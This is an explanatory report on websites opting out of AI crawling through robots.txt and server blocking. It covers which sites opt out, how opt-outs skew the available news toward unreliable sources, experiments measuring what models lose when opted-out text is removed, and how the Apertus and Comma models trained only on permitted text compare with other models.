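Many websites now block AI crawlers instead of relying on them to cooperate. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and page fetchers on pages with advertising for new domains. In November, 13% of AI bot requests in Cloudflare's data received a "forbidden" response, according to SEOmator. Blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, as long as Cloudflare recognises them.

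### Who opts out

The share of websites that block GPTBot varies widely by type.

| Websites | Block GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 1.9% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Education sites | 9.0% | Same |
| Thousand most visited sites | 25.2% | Same |
| News outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% | Same |
| News outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% | Same |

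Startups want AI systems to mention their products, so they have little reason to block crawlers. (Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI answers.) News publishers sell their articles or advertising next to them, and some have licensed the articles to AI developers. The Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and block others, so a developer without such agreements loses access to these papers.

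Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to disallow AI crawlers, which skews the news available to crawlers that obey robots.txt toward unreliable sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, since ten of the 14 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited websites had no robots.txt limits on AI crawlers.

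The study's sample contained 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17% of the total. If a developer dropped every site that blocked any AI crawler, 1,391 reputable and 627 misinformation sites would remain, and the misinformation share would rise to 31%. This is an extreme case, because most developers would obey only the blocks that name their own crawler, and quality filters might remove some of the misinformation. The real web also has a different mix of sites.

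Server-level blocking may also narrow the gap between reputable and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under ClaudeBot's name, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under another Anthropic crawler name, the difference returned, at 18.0% and 10.2% respectively. Comparing robots.txt files alone can therefore exaggerate how open misinformation sites are.

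Public datasets have shifted somewhat in the expected direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from websites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They don't claim that opt-outs caused these changes. The share of text that a classifier rated as educational grew over a similar period, so the corpus didn't get worse by every measure.

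None of these studies measured how much personal data the websites hold, so their results are relevant to only one of the measures in the EDPB's draft, which is to skip sites that block robots.

### When a person objects

Robots.txt files are public, so anyone can count them, but individuals send their objections privately to companies. Meta's announcements about its objection form, for example, didn't include the number of people who used it. Without such numbers, outsiders can't estimate how much text these objections remove or who wrote it. An objection form from a company that scrapes the web probably reaches far fewer of the people whose data it collects than Meta's form did.

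If the resident in the planning report does find such a form and sends the address of the newspaper page, the developer may be able to remove the page easily. FineWeb-Edu, for example, stores the web address and collection date with every passage, so a developer can look up the page and delete it. The developer could also use its deduplication methods to find near-identical reprints on other sites.

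That search would miss a blogger's paraphrase, and a search for her name would bring up other people who share it. To improve the search, she would have to give the developer more information about herself, which the developer would then have to keep for later crawls.

The newer signals don't solve this problem. Keller and Thomson note that a crawler can tell only that a preference in robots.txt came from the server, not whether it reflects the wishes of the publisher or of someone mentioned on the page. The resident could ask the newspaper to add a line disallowing AI crawlers from the report's URL. But robots.txt files are public, and Koster and colleagues warn that listing a path in one makes the page easier to discover.

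## What a model loses when opted-out websites are removed

In the most direct test so far, removing websites that opt out of AI crawling made almost no difference to a model's general knowledge. Fan and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in whether their training data included those websites. Across ten benchmarks, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the model trained without those websites averaged 42.8%. This result needs some care, because a single unreliable benchmark determines which model has the higher average. The model trained without the websites did worse in medicine and on some kinds of facts.

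### Two ways to measure the gap

The data compliance gap is the difference between two scores. For a benchmark *B*, it is

G(*B*) = S(*B*, all data) − S(*B*, permitted data)

where S is the score of a model trained on the data named in the brackets. A positive gap means that the removed text helped. For the averages above, the gap is 42.5 − 42.8, or −0.3 points. The two models must share everything except their text, and the gap holds only for that design, size and length of training. "Compliance" in this name refers to robots.txt alone, not to data protection law.

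The exact way to measure the gap is to train two models from scratch, one with the opted-out websites and one without. Fan and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters and trained each on 100 billion tokens of text. Each further question, such as what happens if all newspapers opt out, requires another full training run.

Another method takes less compute because it adds the removed text late. The researchers train one model on permitted text and stop before the end. Two copies of it then finish training, one on more permitted text and the other on the same text with removed websites mixed back in. During this last phase, called the cooldown, the learning rate (how strongly each batch of text changes the model) falls to a tenth of its earlier value. In the shorter runs, the cooldown covered the last tenth of training, 10 billion tokens in 4,844 batches of about 2.06 million each.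 In the longer runs, the model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text before a cooldown on another 100 billion tokens.

Adding the removed text late only approximates what a model loses without it, because the model trains on that text briefly and at the end. But this method does show what a developer would gain by licensing a publisher's archive after most of the training is over.

### What the filter took out

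Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Common Crawl, which supplied the text, had obeyed each site's robots.txt file when it visited, so the opted-out text came mostly from sites that opted out later or that had blocked only other companies' crawlers. They checked the January 2025 versions of these files for blocks on crawlers from 11 operators, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Huawei. A company that obeyed only the blocks addressed to its own crawler would remove less text.

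This retroactive filtering removed 8% of the corpus's tokens. The domains that lost the most documents were mostly news, health and science sites, but the overall mix of topics and formats hardly changed. News articles and science and technology pages lost some share, and personal blogs gained some. Large sites opt out much more often than small ones, so plenty of small sites remained to cover the same topics. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), the audit by Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens but on only 3.4% of a random sample. Opt-outs have spread since January 2025, so the same filter would probably remove more today.

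Two features of the design limit what the comparison can detect. FineWeb-Edu's educational filter had already removed most chat, forum talk and everyday writing, so neither model could learn much from such text. Both models were also trained on 100 billion tokens from a corpus of more than a trillion, so neither ran short of text, as a model for a small language might.

This filter imitates only one of the measures in the EDPB's draft guidelines, skipping websites that block robots. It does not act on objections from individuals or check for special categories of data, names or phone numbers. Nor does it skip sites for minors, pages behind a login or directories of home addresses. It also misses refusals that a website states only in its terms of service. A small gap in this experiment is evidence that a model loses little when developers honour robots.txt, but the experiment does not test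 the effect of the other measures.

### Ten benchmarks and one outlier

To find out what would happen if all newspapers refused, Fan and colleagues trained a third model. They removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers from the already filtered corpus, which cut its tokens by another 4%. Together the two filters removed about 12% of the original text. The table shows the three models' scores and the score expected from blind guessing, all in per cent.

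| Benchmark | What it asks | Guessing | All data | Opt-outs respected | News also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
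| PIQA | How to do physical tasks | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | How a passage continues | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

The researchers report an average of 42.6 for the third model. (Its ten printed scores average 42.75, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) Removing the newspapers made no visible difference either.

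The model that respected opt-outs beat the model trained on all the data by 5.3 points on WinoGrande, while the gaps on the other nine benchmarks range from −1.1 to +1.4. Across those nine, the model trained on all the data averages 41.4 and the one that respected opt-outs averages 41.1. Excluding WinoGrande therefore turns a 0.3-point deficit for the model trained on all the data into a 0.3-point lead. The model trained without news also averages 41.4 on the nine.

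There are good reasons to leave WinoGrande out. There is no obvious reason why reading less news and medicine should help a model understand pronouns, and the model with all the data scored barely above chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) also tested how well small models' benchmark scores predict larger models' results. It compared models trained on 25 corpora and checked, for each pair of corpora, whether the one that won with 150 million parameters also won with a billion. The small models picked the winner in 49.7% of pairs on WinoGrande, no better than chance, compared with 93% on ARC-Easy and 89% on MMLU. In the opt-out experiment, the model with all the data led by 0.9 points on ARC-Easy and tied on MMLU.

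Even a difference of 0.9 points may be due to chance. Fan and colleagues trained each model once, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.55 on Social IQA, 0.41 on PIQA and 0.21 on HellaSwag. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 1.1 points for ARC-Challenge. Chance could therefore easily produce the observed gap of 1.3 points, and scores probably vary more for models a fifth of the size. The third model's result is also consistent with chance, since it had the narrowest selection of text but the best ARC-Challenge score of the three.

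If each of the nine gaps has an independent error of about one point, their average has an error of about a third of a point, which is as large as the average gap itself. The experiment makes a general loss of several points very unlikely, but it could not easily distinguish a loss of half a point from no loss.

The other worry is that the model trained on all the data has little to lose on some benchmarks. It scores only 7 points above guessing on MMLU, 2.4 on OpenBookQA and 0.8 on CommonsenseQA. Small models often have this problem. Madaan and colleagues found their 7-billion-parameter models still at chance on MMLU, in its standard format, after 210 billion tokens. But ARC-Easy, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA leave plenty of room for a drop, and the gaps there are 0.9, 0.5, 0 and −0.7, so the null result holds up. These four benchmarks test basic science, common sense and ordinary English,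 which so many pages teach that a model would have to lose a great deal of the web before it failed to learn them.

### Why facts outlive their source

Fan and colleagues attribute the small gap to republication. To see how much of a removed site's text survived elsewhere, they took three of the websites the filter targeted and counted the documents in each corpus that share a run of 50 consecutive word pieces with a page from one of them.

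| Website | Matching documents, all data | Matching documents, opt-outs respected | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

For the New York Times, the share fell by 0.087 percentage points from 0.354%, or about a quarter, after the newspaper's own site was removed. The table slightly understates the filter's effect because the filtered corpus is also smaller. If the number of documents shrank by 8%, as the number of tokens did, the number of matching documents fell by about 31%, 17% and 41%.

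The researchers examined some of the surviving matches and found that the reasons for them differed by site. Text from the New York Times had mostly been copied by other websites. For example, two sites that did not block crawlers were a personal website that carried the newspaper's report on a quantum computing laboratory founded by Google and a NASA partner, and a British entertainment site that quoted a billionaire's opinion piece at length.

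Medical Xpress, by contrast, reprints press releases and agency reports that other sites also reprint. A Stanford announcement about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome also appeared on an Australian health education site, and an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan also appeared in a newspaper. Medical Xpress's share fell least because blocking it removes only one of several outlets for the same material.

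Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, lost the most. Its surviving matches are largely passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and a page by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The users' own answers disappeared because hardly anyone republishes them.

A count of matching passages is a rough guide to what a model can still learn. A document that quotes one paragraph of an article counts as much as a full reprint, so the count overstates how much of the articles remains. It also misses facts that another newspaper reports in its own words, because the two reports share no run of 50 word pieces.

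*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested how removing text from a model's continued training on Persian affected its recall of facts. When the researchers removed 7.8% of the tokens at random, the model recalled facts almost as well as before. Recall dropped when they instead removed text that mentioned the subjects of the test questions, which made up 8.5% of the tokens. Removing only the passages where a subject and the answer appeared together was not enough to suppress the fact, and the researchers suspect that the model inferred it from the rest of the document.

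A robots.txt filter affects most facts much as a random filter would. It removes some mentions of the French Revolution, for example, but leaves thousands. The exceptions are facts that only a few websites carry. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, gives an idea of how many of those are on opted-out websites. After earlier rounds of selection, it had 2,664 questions left from an older benchmark, many of them obscure. It then dropped the 809 questions (30.4%) whose reference page belonged to a publisher that had used the opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the answers surely appear on other pages too, but the share is nearly four times the 8% of tokens that the filter removed from FineWeb-Edu. Dropping these questions also made the benchmark less able to measure what models lose when websites opt out.

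The councillor's vote, described in the local newspaper's planning report, is one of the rare facts. If the newspaper blocks AI crawlers and nobody has reprinted the report, the model will not learn how the councillor voted.

### Where losses did appear

Fan and colleagues examined factual knowledge more closely with Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts questions into categories. The model trained on permitted text did noticeably worse in two of them. Structural questions ask about facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases, and adversarial questions contain claims altered to mislead. The researchers suggest that the scientific and biomedical sites in the removed text contain many tables, and that training on newspapers helps a model resist false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested separately. After much longer training, on 1.7 trillion tokens,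 the gaps on Pinocchio became less prominent.

The researchers expected removing news to hurt performance in two other categories, temporal facts and real-world political claims, but found no drop in either. This is limited evidence that removing news does no harm, because the temporal questions come from edits to Wikipedia articles, so a model can learn the answers from Wikipedia. News was also a modest part of FineWeb-Edu before the removal.

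A Norwegian study found a different result for newspapers. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained Norwegian models with and without collections controlled by publishers. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. Both results can be right, because Norwegian has far fewer websites than English to reprint or retell what a newspaper publishes, and publishers' own collections may hold text that was never on the open web.

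For the late-addition experiments, the researchers picked ten news sites, nine medical sites and six mathematics and science sites from the 50 domains that had lost the most documents. They tested each group separately by restoring it during the cooldown. The table gives the results for the longer runs.

| Restored in the cooldown | Reuters-QA (news) | Pinocchio temporal | PubMedQA (medicine) | Pinocchio domain-specific (health, science) | SciQ (science) |
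|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| News | 64.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
| Medical sites | 65.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 65.3 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

Only restoring medical sites had a clear effect. Adding back sites such as WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central raised the score on PubMedQA, which asks questions drawn from biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0. Restoring news should not change medical knowledge, so the other rows indicate how much the score varies by chance. They range from 61.2 to 61.6. The score for health and science claims rose by 2.4 points, while the other rows differed by at most 1.1 points.

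Removing the medical sites did not lower the PubMedQA score in the shorter runs. After training on 100 billion tokens, the model scored 57.4 without those sites and 57.0 with them. The medical gap on this test therefore appears in only one pair of long runs. It is the study's best evidence of a loss, but the comparison still needs to be repeated.

Medicine may also have stood out because there was more medical text to restore. The nine medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, the science sites 1.4 billion and the news sites about one billion. Fan and colleagues mixed each group back in at its natural proportion. Even measured against FineWeb-Edu alone, the medical text was less than 1% of the cooldown text and the news text less than 0.1%. That is probably too little news for a model to show the benefit of the BBC and the New York Times, so the flat news scores in the table are weak evidence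 about the value of a newspaper archive. The science scores are also limited evidence, because SciQ tests the recall of textbook facts, and the researchers acknowledge that their models were too small for them to evaluate mathematical reasoning.

A final set of tests concerned a single newspaper. The team took 12,800 New York Times articles from the unfiltered corpus, gave each model the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The longest stretch that matched the original word for word was on average 8% shorter for the model that had respected opt-outs. Shorter and longer openings gave similar reductions. Memorisation was slight in both models, which the researchers put down to their size. (What models memorise about people is a separate matter, taken up later.)

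The team also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in the articles. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly, and the model trained without the refusing sites answered 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, and some loss is likely. But guessing alone gives 25%, and with 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the gap between the two models. The model trained on permitted text for 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, higher than the shorter-trained model whose training data included the newspaper. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles. A large model can therefore answer most of the questions, while the small models had learned almost none of the answers from any source.

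### Would a larger model lose more?

Fan and colleagues leave this open, noting that larger models memorise more and faster. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the same comparison with larger models. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) applied the same retroactive filter to the training data of a full-scale model, but measuring the gap would require a second model trained without the filter. For now, the evidence has to come from related experiments.

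Tests on a small model can completely miss the loss from removing websites, because the model may learn almost none of their facts even when they are included. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text, so models could learn these facts only from the biographies. With the mixture held constant, models below a certain size learned almost none of the facts, while slightly larger models learned most of them. The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold. Models with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the text and reached 80% when they made up 40%. More training did not help below the threshold. In one run, a small model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

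Gu and colleagues attribute this pattern to a model's limited capacity, which training fills with whatever reduces prediction errors most. A small model reduces its errors more by using that capacity for general patterns of language than for specialised facts that rarely appear in its training data. A larger model has room for both. They confirmed the pattern with facts from Wikipedia and warn that a small model's results on a small source may be little or no guide to a larger model's results.

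A 1.5-billion-parameter model might therefore learn nothing from a specialist publisher even if the publisher is in the corpus. The gap would then be zero because the model was too small to learn from the publisher. A larger model that did learn from it would show a loss if the publisher were removed. This caution applies to facts with a single source, since removing one of many sources leaves the model with nearly the same exposure to a fact.

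A second line of work supplies a formula. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games, web text and several other kinds of data while withholding part of what teaches one particular skill. They mostly did this by leaving the text in place and switching off the training signal for the relevant words or moves. They then compared models that were equally good at everything else. If a model keeps a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill, its odds of a correct answer are

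odds(*f*) = odds(1) × (*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

Here odds(1) are the odds for a model that keeps all the examples, and *τ* measures how much the rest of the corpus teaches the same skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. For the chess skill of getting out of check, *τ* fell from about 0.15 in weaker models to about 0.015 in better ones. General training teaches some of the skill, but its contribution looks smaller as the fully trained model improves.

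The table works out the formula for a question that a model with all the text would answer correctly half the time.

| Share of the relevant text kept | Weaker model (*τ* = 0.15) | Better model (*τ* = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 48% | 48% |
| 30% | 28% | 24% |
| None | 12% | 1.5% |

If opt-outs removed 8% of the text on every subject, weak and strong models alike would lose about two points, too little for the ten benchmarks to show reliably. The loss is serious only for subjects with most of their text on websites that have opted out, and for those subjects it grows as models improve. Text from these websites counts as kept if it is reprinted on a website that has not opted out.

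The numbers in the table are only illustrative, because the values of *τ* come from chess, and websites differ from chess moves in many ways. The formula also predicted, without adjustment, how well 7-billion-parameter models knew the capitals of countries, but for most other skills Marosi and Antal had to fit an extra parameter. They found no trend in *τ* with model size itself. Instead, *τ* varied with how well the model predicted the rest of its text, which large models usually do better.

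Their account agrees with an earlier experiment on medicine. Marosi and Antal report that Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the filter set back larger models more. Rathi and Radford were trying to remove a whole subject for safety reasons, whereas robots.txt removes only some publishers. Still, their result is a reason to expect the medical gap on PubMedQA to widen with scale, and it fits the same pattern that the gap appeared only in the longer runs.

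*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of quality filters, supports a similar expectation. It examines training with plenty of computing power but too little text. Large enough models, given enough training, performed better when trained on loosely filtered web text than on strictly filtered text, even though the loosely filtered text contained more junk. The opted-out websites are mostly high-quality, so for a developer who is running out of text, losing them should reduce performance more than it did for a small model trained on less than a tenth of its corpus.

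Developers may need relatively little data to add a missing skill later. When Marosi and Antal gave the withheld examples back to their best chess models, the models acquired the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model would have needed, or between 3% and 7.5% including a short warm-up to restart training. They also cut text about the programming language Rust to 3% of its normal amount while training a 7-billion-parameter model, which recovered quickly once the text returned. A company that trains on permitted text and later signs a licence with a medical publisher would not have to start again. The rise in PubMedQA scores after a brief cooldown is a small-scale example.

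Repeating the main experiment with a larger model would mostly require more computing power. Fan and colleagues have already published lists of more than 487,000 English-language and 333,000 multilingual domains that restrict AI crawlers, and have labelled each document in FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and the multilingual FineWeb2 by whether its website permits crawling. A team able to train two 7-billion-parameter models could measure the gap directly, and could use FineWeb2 to measure it in languages where fewer websites repeat newspaper reporting.

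## Whether models built only on permitted text keep up

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of opt-outs on two small models. A developer who restricts training data has to build a whole model under that restriction, and users will compare it with models from less strict developers. Two projects have built models of a useful size this way. The Swiss Apertus models were trained on the open web, excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers, and the Comma models were trained only on openly licensed text. Apertus performed about as well as other models whose developers publish their data, and Comma matched models from about two years earlier. Both are far behind the best models. The data restrictions probably explain less of that gap for Apertus than for Comma.

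### Apertus: the open web without refusals

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team published the training code and the scripts that rebuild the corpus, so outsiders can check what text was used.

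To find opt-outs, the team ranked web domains by how much text they contribute to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2. It took the top million English and the top million non-English domains, ran the same robots.txt check as Fan and colleagues, and removed the blocked pages from every crawl since 2013. If it could not get a domain's robots.txt file, it kept that domain's text.

| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss |
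|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | about 8% |
| FineWeb2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | about 4% |

Most of the loss in the second row was in the larger European languages, so small languages, which have the least text to spare, lost little to opt-outs. The totals also depend on the team's decision to honour blocks on any company's crawler. Of the English documents the team counted as removed, blocks on OpenAI's GPTBot covered 82%, while blocks on Meta's crawler covered only 18%.

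Treating silence as permission keeps far more data than requiring a known "yes". *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the opt-out rule removed about 2% of a newly added collection of web pages with images. Keeping only domains whose robots.txt files were on record would have removed about 96%, because nearly all of the collection came from domains the team had never checked.

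The 2025 pipeline also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The team skipped this step for maths and code, where pattern matching produces too many false positives. In nine languages, the team used a classifier to score documents for toxicity and dropped the worst 5%, except in collections it already considered clean, such as FineWeb-Edu. It trained the models with the Goldfish loss to discourage word-for-word memorization.

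Apertus applies some of the measures on the EDPB's draft list by excluding websites that block robots, filtering by pattern and taking precautions against memorisation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe no filter for health or other special categories of data and no way for individuals to object before training. The planning report would pass through unchanged, including the names and the mention of asthma, unless the newspaper had blocked a crawler. Apertus's scores therefore show what a large model can do under a few of the measures, but not how much the full list would reduce performance.

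### Where Apertus falls behind

In 2025 the team compared Apertus with fully open models, whose developers publish their data and code, and with open-weight models, whose developers publish only the finished parameters. On six tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

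On MMLU's exam questions, Apertus scored 65.2%, well below Llama's 75.9% and Qwen's 83.3%. OLMo 2, a fully open model with less than half as many parameters, reached 71.9%. Apertus did better on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. Both sizes of Apertus beat every other fully open model in the comparison, though the large Llama and Qwen models still scored higher.

The larger Apertus model's weak exam scores may be due to a low learning rate rather than the filtering of its training data. On MMLU, it was 10.7 points behind the Llama model of its size, while the smaller Apertus was only 1.8 points behind. Filtering could produce this pattern if large models lose more when sources are removed. But when Xu and colleagues continued training the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling its peak learning rate gave better results, and they concluded that the original rate had probably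 been too low. The model may therefore have learned less than it could have from the text it had.

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, is further evidence. The team trained the first Apertus models on another 4 trillion tokens (2 trillion for the larger model), including images and audio, and applied the opt-outs in the same way. The table compares the larger models' scores, in per cent, before any fine-tuning. The first Apertus's MMLU score differs from the one above because here the models write out their reasoning before they answer.

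| Test | Apertus 70B (2025) | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 32B (fully open) | Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 61.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| Global-MMLU, the same in many languages | 56.3 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 54.0 | 70.7 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 55.9 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 98.7 |
| Average of six multilingual tests | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

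Scores rose by 17 points in mathematics and 29 in programming, even though the opt-out rule was not relaxed. The new mixture put much more weight on these subjects, which made up 41% of the text in the last main stage of training. So the opt-outs can't have been the main cause of Apertus's early weakness in them. That weakness came largely from the choice of permitted text, and perhaps from too little of it.

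The exam scores are harder to interpret. Apertus 1.5 is 18 points behind a Qwen model with fewer than half as many parameters. Without access to Qwen's training data, outsiders can't tell how much of that gap comes from the websites Apertus leaves out and how much from other differences, such as the amount of training or the selection of text. The gap nearly disappears on the six multilingual tests, which mostly cover everyday reasoning and sentence comprehension. The smaller Apertus 1.5 beats Qwen3.5 9B on these tests, 49.5 to 48.3.

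Qwen also trails the best models. Xu and colleagues write that the most capable models are available only through their owners' services, and that fully open models still lag behind open-weight ones. A developer who respects opt-outs today gets a useful model, especially for languages other than English, but not a frontier model.

An accident during the training of Apertus 1.5 hints at what kind of text loss seriously harms a model. In the first attempt at the smaller model, the launch scripts missed the collections of high-quality English web text, maths and code because the files were scattered across personal directories. Benchmark scores fell and did not recover, and the team discarded the run. The team had also set the learning rate too high, so the missing text is not the only possible cause.

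### Comma: openly licensed text alone

A developer who wants express permission for every text has far less text to train on. For the web portion of the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable Creative Commons marker. Such a marker may apply only to a single photo on the page, so they checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept only those that license everything they publish. After filtering, 58 gigabytes remained.

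The team cut the collection from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes when cleaning it for training, mostly by discarding low-quality code. In the final mixture, research papers make up about a third of the tokens, questions and answers from StackExchange 13%, code 13%, and web pages and Wikimedia sites 9% each. Openly licensed news sites account for 0.04%, even though the model trains on their articles six times. A model trained on this mixture learns about current affairs mainly from encyclopaedias and official documents.

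Before training the large models, Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile outperformed those trained on three earlier collections of permitted text on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a dataset of ordinary scraped pages, scored highest on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did better than the FineWeb model on MMLU and the school science questions of ARC, but clearly worse on three tests of common sense.

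For HellaSwag, one of these benchmarks, the researchers cite earlier work showing that scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which their collection hardly contains. Personal blogs also contain a lot of personal data, so a strict privacy filter might remove some of the same text as a strict licence rule and damage the same abilities, though this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

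Both Comma models have 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat Llama 1 and other models of the same size and token count on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong in exam knowledge and programming but weaker on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2.

The comparison showed in 2025 that openly licensed text could produce a model about as good as Llama 1 and 2, which date from 2023, with about the same amount of training, but not that it could match the best models then available. Kandpal and colleagues included one of these for reference, Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most benchmarks. The comparison with Llama is also loose, because the models differ in more than the licences of their training text. Comma's developers could draw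 on two more years of research into data selection, which may have made up for some of the disadvantage of using only openly licensed text.

Much less permitted text is available in languages other than English. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, assembled the largest collection of openly licensed German text, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. A training run of 1 trillion tokens would have to go through it more than six times.

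Its contents are also old. News makes up 47% of the tokens, but nearly all of it comes from digitised archives of public-domain newspapers, the biggest of which covers 1671 to 1994. The only current news is about 10 million tokens from Wikinews. Another third of the collection is literature whose copyright has expired. This old text causes few problems under copyright law or the GDPR, because it is out of copyright and much of it names only dead people, whom the GDPR does not protect. But a model that learned German from it would know little about the present and might write in the style of a 19th-century newspaper.

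### One recipe, nine datasets

Apertus and Comma differ from their rivals in too many ways for a comparison to show how much training only on permitted text reduces performance. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of nine datasets, with the same design and training procedure and 300 billion tokens per model. Six datasets contain text under mixed or unknown licences. The other three are the filtered Common Pile, the English part of an older collection called Common Corpus, and a newer collection called MixtureVitae.

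*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset of 211 billion tokens as "permissive-first", which is looser than openly licensed. Besides openly licensed text, the dataset includes pages found by searching for licence keywords, and government websites that state no licence, which the team justifies by the American doctrine of fair use. A large part consists of mathematics, programming and reasoning exercises, many written by language models. The team also removed English Wikipedia's biographies of living people so that models would memorise fewer facts about them. This is closer than anything in Apertus to the EDPB's suggestion of skipping pages that identify people.

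The table shows the share of questions that each of the largest models answered correctly. The last column is the average for the nine other tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (mixed licences) | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Common Pile (filtered) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
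| Common Corpus (English) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

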